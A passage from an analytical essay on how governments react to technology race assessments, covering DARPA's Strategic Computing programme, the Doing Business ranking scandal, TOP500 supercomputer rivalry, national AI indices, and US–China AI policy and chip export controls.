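DARPA's response began with a plan that its officials wanted to carry out anyway. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress and that universities needed more money to pursue it. In September 1982 he proposed a six-year programme costing between $648 million and $730 million. He justified the spending by pointing to competition with Japan, noting that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

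By the next draft, in May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the main external threat. Kahn had added military uses, such as an electronic assistant for pilots, but the core of the programme was still chips, computer design and AI. That one rival so easily replaced another suggests that neither had inspired the original idea.

The public version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), makes its case with battlefield problems, such as a radar that lost track of four approaching aircraft when they suddenly flew off in different directions. The plan budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and estimated the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. Congress approved the programme in December 1983, and it cost about a billion dollars over ten years.

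Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had both visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in computing and were taking the wrong approach. Cooper nevertheless presented Japan as a threat in private conversations with members of Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. Some of his listeners were already more worried than he was. Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and recommended giving the agency substantially more than the $50 million it had asked for.

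For Cooper, the Japanese lead was a sales argument, but many in Congress, which controlled the money, believed in it. Roland and Shiman think that fear of Japan did more than the other arguments to sell the programme to Congress. Since Congress also heard arguments about new weapons and a stronger technological base, nobody can say how much it would have approved without that fear.

American companies responded too. In January 1983 a group of them formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to share the cost of long-term research, partly in imitation of Japanese consortia. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of almost $70 million. Congress helped in 1984 with a lasting change to antitrust law, which cut the damages such joint ventures could face to a third of the normal level.

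*Project START*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes MCC as one of several responses to "Japan's challenge". The others were Britain's Alvey programme and ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology. Alvey began in 1983 with a five-year budget of about £350 million, of which the government was to pay £200 million and industry the rest. ESPRIT's first phase began in 1984 with a budget of about 1.5 billion European currency units (the forerunner of the euro), of which companies paid half. Both programmes also reflected older worries about competition from American companies such as IBM, so their budgets were not wholly a response to the Japanese announcement.

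Some officials and researchers welcomed the alarm, which was useful to those who already wanted a larger research budget. A paper from the early years of Strategic Computing, made available by the Nautilus Institute (2012), says the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress in computing.

### How the project ended

The Japanese project ended in 1992 after spending more than $400 million. Its researchers had built working computers with hundreds of processors and written new software for them, but had not produced the machines originally planned, which were meant to converse and reason. Meanwhile, ordinary computers had become so much faster and cheaper that few companies wanted specialised ones. The government offered the software free to anyone.

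DARPA did not reach machine intelligence either. By the late 1980s it had shifted towards supercomputers for scientific work. Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel had expressed doubts about the programme in 1984. Robert Everett, a pioneer of computerised air defence, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than extra computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computers, feared that the programme would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended powerful small computers, which were already improving quickly in the commercial market.

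Brooks was right about where much of the progress would come from. His advice also suggests that race assessments can do harm that doesn't show up in budgets, because a claim that a rival is ahead draws attention to the rival's goal, even when the rival has chosen badly. Anyone who asked only whether Japan would be first to build a thinking machine would have overlooked the desktop computer. The American programme was broader than the Japanese one, however, and produced useful work on networks, chip production and parallel computing.

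### Which alarm drew a response

Both alarms moved money, but the evidence for the later links is much stronger in the missile case.

| Link | Missile gap | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Leaks of secret estimates, speeches and Soviet boasts | A Japanese announcement, a popular book and testimony to Congress |
| Belief | Strong in the Air Force and Senate; Eisenhower was sceptical | Strong in Congress; Cooper and Kahn were sceptical |
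| Changed behaviour | More and faster weapons programmes, some of them already planned | New research programmes, some of them already planned |
| A rival's response | A large Soviet build-up in the later 1960s, probably in part a reply | No clear sign that Japan sped up or spent more in reply |
| A more intense race | Yes, but the alarm's share is uncertain | A burst of spending in the West, with little sign of a continuing contest with Japan |

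The difference may be due to what the money bought. Minuteman missiles could destroy Soviet cities, so Soviet leaders had to take them into account whatever the Americans' motives. DARPA's research grants did not directly threaten Japan, which depended on the United States for its defence. In the formal models' terms, enmity was high in the first case and low in the second.

Senior officials who doubted the alarms also did little to calm them. Eisenhower disputed the missile gap but could not reveal the evidence that would have settled the argument, and his opponents mistook his confidence for complacency. Cooper could have told Congress that Japan was behind, but that would have weakened the case for his own budget.

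## Rankings that governments compete on: Doing Business and the TOP500

The missile gap and the Fifth Generation alarm each happened once, so it is hard to tell what the American government would have done without them. An annual ranking of almost every country gives researchers far more to compare. The best-studied example is the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, which was unrelated to AI but shows how governments respond to being ranked every year.

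### Reforms chosen for the score

The World Bank collected data on the time and cost required to start a company, get a building permit or pay taxes in each country. It published its first full ranking in 2006 and eventually covered 190 countries. A country rose by making these procedures faster or cheaper for companies, and got almost no credit for anything else its regulations achieved, such as protecting workers.

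*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) gives the fullest account of the ranking's influence. It quotes a 2005 paper in which Bank staff explained the appeal of a single rank: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." Within a year, leaders from Algeria, Malawi, Mali and other countries had reportedly asked the Bank for specific advice on improving their standing. In English-language news stories from 2016, Doshi and colleagues found senior officials from 26 countries discussing the index, and officials from half of those countries had named a target. Indonesia's president wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th, and Vladimir Putin had ordered that Russia rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

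By 2015 more than 50 governments had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 countries with committees made 2.7 relevant reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. The committees may not have caused this difference, since governments keen on reform may be more likely to set one up, and the Bank had no record of when each committee began. But countries with committees also gained about twice as many places for each reform (1.03 against 0.55), which is harder to explain by keenness alone. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the committees chose reforms for their effect on the score.

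Many of these countries might have cut red tape anyway, since business regulation was already getting lighter. Doshi and colleagues therefore compared the years before and after the first full ranking in 134 countries, using four measures of how hard it is to start a company. The table converts their results into percentages. Each figure shows how far a measure fell each year below the level predicted from its value the year before and other factors, such as national income and World Bank loans.

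| Measure | Drop from 2006, ignoring the existing trend | Drop from 2006, allowing for the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | 10% | None |
| Cost | 11% | 5% |
| Number of procedures | 3.5% | 2% |
| Days | 8% | 3% (not significant) |

Once the analysis accounts for the trend, only the results for cost and procedures are statistically significant, and only at the 10 percent level. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest, but they would add up over time because, in the model, most of each year's level carries over to the next. Based on the model's coefficients, the cost of starting a company would eventually be about 15 percent lower and the number of procedures about 9 percent lower.

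The comparison cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of anything else that changed around 2006, because every country entered the analysis as "ranked" in the same year. It could also miss part of the ranking's effect. The Bank had put data online since 2002 and named the best and worst performers in 2005, so some governments may have started to respond early.

### Why a minister cares about a rank

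Ministers care about a rank partly because they think investors do. To test whether investors care, Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals four economic facts about India without naming the country. One group read only these facts, a second also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, and a third also read that it ranked 130th.

On a seven-point scale, investors who saw a rank of 130th were 1.13 points less willing to recommend investing than those who saw 30th. The 130th-place group was 0.98 points less willing than investors who saw no rank, although adjusting for the investors' backgrounds reduced this gap to 0.59 (p = 0.096). Investors who saw 30th were barely more willing than those who saw no rank. This suggests that a bad rank hurts a government more than a good one helps. Real investors know much more about a country than four facts and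 a rank, so the experiment can't show that ranks affect actual investment.

Voters are a second audience for rankings. A smaller experiment, with members of the Indian public, comes closer to the psychology of a race because it tested how people react to a rival's rank. Doshi and colleagues told all participants that India ranked 130th but varied the rank they gave for China. People who saw a high Chinese rank thought India's own rank mattered more and gave higher priority to improving the business climate.

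Narendra Modi used the Doing Business ranking to influence voters, investors and officials. While campaigning to become India's prime minister, he blamed the governing party for the country's poor rank. In office he promised to reach 50th place, and later 30th, and he mentioned the goal on almost every foreign trip. His officials drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the World Bank's indicators, and the government cut the time needed to register a company from 27 days to one. It also ranked India's states. During an election in Bihar, Modi's finance minister attacked the state's leader because Bihar had come 21st.

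India later rose thirty places in one year, to 100th. Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have pursued reforms without the ranking, but that it influenced which ones he chose. If AI rankings work the same way, they may affect what governments compete on more than how hard they compete.

### Seven places for China

A country could rise in the Doing Business ranking without making life easier for any company. The World Bank scored rules as written, and a study that Doshi and colleagues cite found little relationship between its scores and what companies reported in surveys. Companies in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than companies in higher-ranked countries.

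Some Doing Business ranks were also false. In August 2020, the World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* disclosed suspicious changes to the data behind two editions, and the Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), covers improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

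According to the Press Herald, the lawyers concluded that the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and the office of its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed staff to change China's data. China was about to drop to 85th place. According to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, staff tried adding Hong Kong's data to China's, and when that failed they changed three indicators. China stayed at 78th, its position the year before. The Bank was trying to raise capital from its members at the time. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Verdict reports that staff also had orders to raise Saudi Arabia's score after Jordan seemed to have beaten it. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice.

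The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021. The affair is good evidence that powerful people believed ranks mattered, since they would not have taken such a risk over seven places if they thought investors and voters would ignore the difference. It also shows the danger of letting an organisation rank the governments that pay it. Companies that test AI models can have similar conflicts of interest.

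### How a supercomputer gets on the list

Supercomputer rankings are more like AI rankings, because the competitors are rival powers and the machines have military uses. The TOP500 list began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, and its organisers now publish it every June and November. To enter, a computer's operators run a test called Linpack and submit the result.

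In the test, the computer solves a very large set of linear equations. Solving n equations with n unknowns takes about (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations, and the score is that number divided by the time taken. According to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), China's LineShine, which currently holds first place, solved 37.6 million equations at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion operations per second. By that formula, the run took about four and a half hours. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist, introduced the Linpack test and is one of the list's founders.

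A Linpack score is much harder to dispute than an estimate of Soviet missiles was, but it measures only one kind of performance. A computer that does arithmetic quickly but moves data slowly can score very well on Linpack and do badly on other work. Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine that took first place in 2016, reached 74 percent of its theoretical speed on Linpack but 0.3 percent on a test that depends more on moving data.

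### From the Earth Simulator to TaihuLight

In June 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator, built for climate research, entered the TOP500 in first place, about five times as fast as the best American machine. Dongarra called it "Computenik". In 2004 Congress passed a law to revive high-end computing at the Department of Energy, and that November IBM's Blue Gene/L took back first place for the United States. IBM had announced the Blue Gene project in 1999, so the project did not begin as a response to the Earth Simulator.

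China first topped the TOP500 in November 2010 with Tianhe-1A. Two months later, President Obama told Congress that China had just become home to "the world's fastest computer" (speech text in the Obama Presidential Library). He said the competition should challenge Americans, not discourage them. In a 2012 assessment later released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), government experts still considered the United States the world leader, based on the size and diversity of its technical resources and workforce.

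Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors, took first place in June 2013 and kept it for six lists in a row. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department added the university that built both Tianhe machines, along with three Chinese supercomputing centres, to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. The rule (Federal Register, 2015) cites national security. Officials believed that the two machines were "used in nuclear explosive activities", according to the notice quoted in Benton's *US Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China*. First place had drawn attention to the machines, but the US government would have worried about a computer that helped to design nuclear weapons whatever its rank.

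Five months later Obama signed *Creating a National Strategic Computing Initiative* (White House, 2015), an order whose stated policy was to "sustain and enhance" American leadership. One of its goals was an exascale computer, which could perform a billion billion operations per second. The order mentions competition with other nations but neither China nor the TOP500. A White House briefing that December, *The National Strategic Computing Initiative* (Szulman, 2015), came closer to the language of the list by including "U.S. home to world's most capable machines" among the initiative's aims.

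Advocates of more spending then gained two new arguments from the list. eWeek's *U.S. Risks Losing Edge in HPC, Supercomputing, Report Says* (2016) pointed out that in November 2015 the number of American systems fell to its lowest since 1993, while China's count almost tripled to 109. In June 2016 TaihuLight took first place with nearly three times Tianhe-2's score, using processors designed and made in China.

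That September about 60 people, 40 of them from government agencies and the rest from industry, universities and other organisations, met in Maryland to discuss what TaihuLight meant for the United States. The resulting report for the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), begins with TaihuLight's test result. It concludes from this and other Chinese advances that "China has attained a near-peer status with the U.S. in HPC". Many participants thought China could be ahead by 2020, and they called for a "surge" of government investment lasting about ten years.

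The participants had considered more than the rank. Earlier Chinese machines had performed impressively only on benchmarks, but scientists were using TaihuLight for advanced research, and three of the six finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in the field, were Chinese. Participants from industry also warned that Americans easily misread China's motives, because the Chinese researchers they met saw computing primarily as a way to develop their country. Still, many participants worked for organisations that would benefit from a surge. Feldman's (2017) article about the report, on the TOP500's own website, had "doomsday scenario" in its headline.

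Much of the American effort was under way before TaihuLight appeared. The White House had asked for $318 million for the initiative in February 2016, according to NITRD's *SC16 Panel NSCI update* (2016). Around the end of that year, the Department of Energy brought forward its target for a first exascale machine from 2023 to 2021, which suggests that the Chinese result sped up the effort. The machine, Frontier, topped the list in 2022.

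China's response to the export restrictions is easier to trace. The builders of Tianhe-2 had planned to upgrade it with newer Intel chips. When they couldn't get those, they designed their own, and the upgraded machine was on the list by 2018. TaihuLight came from a separate team that was already making its own processors. The participants in the Maryland meeting had concluded that export controls "do little to retard the development of foreign competition". The Chinese engineers were responding to the loss of a supplier, and the ranking had at most drawn attention to them.

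### China stops submitting

Chinese institutions used to be keen to enter the TOP500. Dongarra says in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* that a place in the top ten was "a trophy a country had to boast about". A high ranking later became a risk. In April 2021 the Commerce Department added seven more Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including the centre in Wuxi that housed TaihuLight and the Shanghai designers of its processor (Federal Register, 2021). The list then included every Chinese centre that had held first place, along with several that never had.

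By then, specialists believed that China had built at least two exascale machines, but it had not submitted them. A Chinese scientist said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of the worsening relationship with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. Asia Financial reported a similar explanation from Dongarra, who said Beijing feared even tougher American measures if it boasted. Neither explanation is official, but both fit the timing.

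The older Chinese systems dropped off more slowly. China had 134 on the list in June 2023 and 63 in November 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*. By November 2026 it had 18. China also publishes its own list of 100 machines. Their combined speed in 2024 was 1.406 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. El Capitan, the fastest American computer, was faster on its own. Few specialists think the Chinese list is complete.

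For several years, nobody could tell from the TOP500 which country had the fastest computer. Frontier was first in 2022, but Dongarra believed that China had faster machines. He said in Chik's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that the missing entries "alter the historical information that the list conveys". An assessment can defeat itself in this way when a competitor expects a high rank to bring punishment and stops supplying the facts. The experiments and sports records could not show this effect because their competitors could not hide their performance.

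Such secrecy can reduce risk in the simplest race models, but it makes it harder for rivals to check that they are all holding back, and it allows alarms like the missile gap.

### Back in first place

China returned in June 2026 with LineShine, in Shenzhen. Which country has the better machine depends on the test, as the scores in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) show:

| Test | LineShine | El Capitan |
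|---|---|---|
| Linpack, the basis of the ranking | 2.198 exaflops (1st) | 1.809 exaflops (2nd) |
| HPCG, which depends more on moving data | 22.00 petaflops (1st) | 17.41 petaflops (2nd) |
| HPL-MxP, which is closer to AI work | 7.92 exaflops (4th) | 16.7 exaflops (1st) |

The supercomputing analyst Addison Snell says in The Standard's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), "What I'm surprised by is that they submitted it." The Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List since 2021 and LineShine uses Chinese processors, so the centre probably had little left to lose from publicity. Even so, Dongarra notes that the centre did not state who made the processors or how. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thinks China hopes to persuade the world that export controls are useless.

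Goodrich also says that LineShine would not be in the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their machines. Most of them don't. In 2025, Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim found that a computer belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. The list therefore leaves out much of the computing power that matters most for AI.

First place is still just as useful to governments. When LineShine kept first place in November, People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) presented the result as proof of "the leading edge of Chinese supercomputing". Xinhua, another state outlet, reported in *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) that the same list included 163 American systems and ranked China seventh by number of systems.

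### Ranking whole countries on AI

Rankings of countries on AI have no single test like Linpack. Their makers combine dozens of statistics and must decide how much each one counts. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stanford University tool that compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, such as research papers, private investment and AI laws. A panel of experts sets the weights. The Global AI Index, from the British news organisation Tortoise Media, covers 83 countries and uses 122 indicators.

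Stanford's and Tortoise's AI rankings can disagree widely. In 2024 Stanford ranked the United Arab Emirates fifth, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024), while Tortoise ranked it twentieth, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024). Tortoise gives credit for a government's AI strategy, so a country may be able to gain points by publishing one, much as the World Bank's Doing Business ranking rewarded rules on paper.

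Governments have had encouragement to use such indices. In the World Economic Forum's *How countries can build an effective AI strategy* (2022), the advice is to monitor indicators over time, with Tortoise's index as one of the examples. Some governments have gone further and made a rank their goal:

- **Vietnam's** 2021 strategy aims for a place among the top four countries in South-East Asia for AI research and applications by 2030, according to Chatham House. The government made an agreement with the chip maker Nvidia in December 2024, but that says little about how much public money followed the target.
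- **South Korea** wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Its president, Lee Jae-myung, proposed a 2026 budget with 10.1 trillion won for AI, about three times the previous year's figure.
- **Saudi Arabia's** National Strategy for Data and AI, launched in 2020, set a goal of reaching the top 15 by 2030, along with a target of about $20 billion in investment.

South Korea's spending rose after the government set its goal, but the country is a leading producer of memory chips and would have had reason to invest in AI without any ranking. Many governments also want to depend less on foreign technology, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes this wish for "AI sovereignty" as an emerging central principle of national AI policy. Stronger evidence that a ranking influenced spending would be a budget that matched an index's indicators as closely as Modi's 46 proposals matched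 the World Bank's.

Saudi Arabia offers a rough test of how much the rank itself matters. In 2024 it rose from 31st to 14th in Tortoise's index, meeting its goal of a top-15 place six years early. The government could have eased its efforts if the rank had been its main purpose, but in May 2025 it launched Humain, a new state-owned AI company.

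## China's 2017 AI plan and the American reply

South Korea and Saudi Arabia each chose a rank to aim for. China had set a higher goal in July 2017, when its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2022, the United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips. Both governments published reasons for what they did, so readers can check which decisions referred to the rival's position, rather than assume that each government took the other's statements as proof that it had to hurry.

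### The Go matches

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player, in three straight games. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told The New York Times that Lee's defeat had a profound effect on Chinese politicians and was a kind of Sputnik moment that opened the way for new funding. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) reprints their account, which is the most direct evidence of AlphaGo's political effect, although Quartz points out that the Times didn't name the professors.

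Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China who now invests in start-ups there, made the idea of a Sputnik moment famous in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which identified the moment as Ke Jie's defeat. Newsweek (2019) repeated the story and said that most of China had watched the match, but the authorities had blocked live video of it at the last minute.

The dates don't support Lee's version. The State Council finished its plan on 8 July 2017, six weeks after Ke Jie's last game. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* reported that AI was already part of China's national innovation strategy by then. In February the country's economic planning agency had promised to fund a deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu.

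The first AlphaGo match is a better candidate for the start of Chinese AI policy, but the policy is older than that too. In May 2016 the government issued a three-year AI plan, translated by CSET as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Its stated purpose was to carry out a 2015 policy for using the internet to support economic growth. AlphaGo probably did make AI a higher priority for the leadership and bring it more money.

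AlphaGo, like OpenAI's o1, was a product rather than a race assessment. Rivals could react to it without any published claim about who was ahead.

### The American reports of 2016

In October 2016 the White House published a general report on AI and a separate research plan. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommended monitoring AI in other countries, to get "early warning of important changes arising elsewhere". But its case for more research money was mainly economic. Federal agencies had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council argued that companies underinvest in basic research because others share the benefits. It listed six governments that had discussed AI with American officials, including those of Japan, Germany and Poland but not China's.

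The research plan, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, did compare countries. It counted journal articles that mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural network" and found that the United States was "no longer leading the world in publication numbers". It presented this as a sign that research was becoming more global. The South China Morning Post reported that China had "effectively eclipsed" the United States in the number of deep learning papers. Futurism's headline, "China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research", did not mention that the comparison covered only the number of deep learning papers.

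The count was a poor guide to who led in AI. It covered only journal articles on one technique, and AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The plan's second chart included only articles that had been cited at least once, which is a low bar. As with the missile forecasts, a government published a limited comparison and other people turned it into a claim about who was winning.

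### What the State Council planned

Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, put the Chinese plan into English within two weeks. It set targets for three dates:

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the most advanced level in the world | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
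| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said that "the world's major developed countries" were issuing AI strategies to strengthen their economies and protect their security. The drafters probably meant the American reports of 2016, among others, but their account of China's strategic situation named no country.

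The plan's own assessment of the race puts China behind. It says that China leads in speech and image recognition and ranks second in scientific papers and patents, but lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and "high-end chips". The plan also gives domestic reasons for its policies, including an ageing population, environmental limits and a difficult economic transition. It calls for caution as well as speed, with a goal that China be able to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025.

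The translators differed over what to make of the plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers argued that it was "not a moonshot". He compared it to a letter to Santa Claus, with many wishes and little explanation of how to fulfil them. He thought some passages were there only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy, and he saw military modernisation as one of several goals, alongside cheaper healthcare and better transport. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster suspected that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, had attached itself to AI to stay relevant. Private companies were doing most of the work, and a government plan might not be decisive.

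Elsa Kania, writing in the same brief, took the plan's military side more seriously. The plan called for civilian and military institutions to share their advances, and for AI to support command decisions and weapons. She thought China might surpass the United States. American officials therefore had reason to worry about the military passages, even if some accounts exaggerated their prominence in the plan.

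### How Americans read the plan

The headline of Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) presented an industrial plan as a declaration of war. Axios also reported that China had promised to catch up with the United States by 2020. The plan's target for that year was to be "in step with globally advanced levels", which in practice meant something similar, but it was American journalists who made the United States the opponent.

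The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published an article arguing that Chinese dominance of AI and its military uses was "not only credible but likely" unless American policy changed massively. The article accepted that China was still behind overall, but called for a surge of attention and funding like the one that followed Sputnik. In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, published on the think tank's website, Laskai described China's approach as old-fashioned central planning with a futuristic twist.

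In early 2018, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) complained of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had surpassed the United States or was leading the world. Jeffrey Ding, then at the University of Oxford, reached a similar view in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) by scoring countries on their hardware, data, research and commercial activity. He gave China 17 points and the United States 33.

Lee's book made a more careful case for China than the idea that it would win because its government had set a target date. He argued that the hardest discoveries in deep learning were already public, so success would now depend on data, determined entrepreneurs and government support, all of which China had. Newsweek's account reported that China had received 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI, though a few very large deals can dominate such a total. Lee was also an investor in the market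 he was describing.

Chinese officials may also have read too much into American plans. In a 2018 lecture to China's legislature, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu put the United States first in a list of countries with national AI strategies (DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates the text). At the time, the United States had only a research plan left over from the previous administration, and American commentators were complaining that the country had no strategy. President Trump's first budget had proposed cuts to agencies that paid for AI research, and he did not launch a national AI initiative until February 2019.

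### The commission's $32 billion

In August 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which stood to gain from government spending on computing.

The commission's *Final Report* (2021) warned that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change. Schmidt and his deputy, the former defence official Robert Work, wrote in their opening letter that they took seriously China's ambition to do so. They judged China to be a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. This is good evidence for the second link, belief, because official advisers based their recommendations on both China's stated goal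 and their own estimate of its progress.

They wanted the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

Congress did not provide the research money, and in May 2024 a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer was still urging it to reach the commission's figure of $32 billion a year. Congress was much more willing to fund chips, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion, mostly in subsidies for factories in the United States. Competition with China helped to win votes for the act. Congress had authorised the subsidy programme in January 2021, two months before the *Final Report* came out, but the commission had made some of its recommendations earlier, so the dates don't rule out its influence.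 Legislators also had a more immediate reason to act, because a chip shortage during the pandemic had forced American car factories to stop work.

The commission's warning therefore had its smallest visible effect on the budget most closely tied to it. Legislators funded the proposal that also promised factories in their states and a solution to the shortage.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

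On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a change in American policy on export controls at an event hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies. For the most advanced chips, Sullivan said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

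The change affects how much an estimate of the lead can matter. An official who wants to stay two generations ahead needs to know the size of the gap, and can relax if it is three. But one who wants the largest possible lead would have no reason to hold back even if an accurate estimate showed a wide gap. This weakens the hope that better information could calm the competition.

Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department required licences to export to China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and equipment for making advanced chips. It also restricted the help Americans could give advanced Chinese chip factories. The formal race models leave out such controls, because a leader in those models can give up some safety to go faster but can't slow its rival down.

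In the department's announcement, a senior official, Thea Rozman Kendler, said that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030". The date in the Chinese plan had become part of the American case for cutting off China's chips, which is the clearest written evidence of a loop. But she was describing China's goal rather than its progress, and she went on to say that China was using its computing power for surveillance and to modernise its armed forces. The controls also relied on the United States and its allies being well ahead in chips, since they would otherwise have had little to withhold.

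### Reasons of their own

Both governments would probably have done much of this anyway. A month before the Chinese plan appeared, the Wilson Center (2017) wrote that China was betting on AI to offset rising labour costs and slowing growth. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), the vice minister of science and technology, Wang Zhigang, presented the plan as a step in a wider strategy of growth through innovation. Some local governments acted before the plan was published, including Tianjin, which announced a $5 billion AI fund in June 2017.

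American officials also had military reasons for restricting sales, which did not depend on who led in AI. They had restricted sales to Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015 because of nuclear weapons research, and had limited sales to the telecommunications company Huawei since 2019. Sullivan also argued that the controls imposed on Russia over the war in Ukraine had shown that such measures could weaken an adversary's forces on the battlefield.

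Biggs's test is to consider what would have happened if the beliefs had been different. If Chinese leaders had thought that the Americans were neglecting AI, they would still have had an ageing workforce and large technology companies that were already investing. They would probably still have written a plan, though perhaps a less ambitious one. If American officials had never heard of the 2030 target, they would still have objected to selling chips that could help China's armed forces. The target made the controls easier to explain to the public and may have made them broader, but no published document shows that it was decisive.

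### China's drive for its own chips

The Chinese response to the controls is easier to trace, because Chinese companies and officials referred to them directly. In December 2022 China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization. In July 2023 it announced its own export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. It cited national security, but few observers doubted that the restrictions were a response to the controls.

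The harder question is whether the controls made China try harder to produce its own chips, since it had been trying for years. In April 2016 President Xi Jinping called dependence on other countries for core technology the greatest hidden danger facing China's internet. The government's main investment fund for the chip industry is older still:

| Phase of the fund | Capital | Increase on the phase before |
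|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan | |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan | 47% |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | 69% |

If the third phase had grown at the same rate as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan. It raised 44 billion more than that, which is one rough measure of what the 2022 controls added. This estimate may be too low, because the second phase came after American restrictions on the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, so its growth already included a reaction to the United States. It may also be too high, because the fund might have grown faster for other reasons.

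The American export controls gave Chinese chip makers customers that a government fund could not easily provide. Chinese technology companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, which left domestic designers short of buyers. According to Reuters, Baidu ordered 1,600 AI chips from Huawei in August 2023 because it expected the American rules to become stricter. In December 2024, after another round of controls, four Chinese industry associations warned their members that American chips were no longer safe or reliable and advised them to buy elsewhere.

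The best-known sign of Chinese progress is weaker evidence that the controls backfired. Many commentators drew that conclusion in August 2023, when Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. But the research firm TechInsights had found a chip made with a similar SMIC process in July 2022, three months before the controls. SMIC had been under narrower American restrictions since 2020, which may have contributed to its progress.

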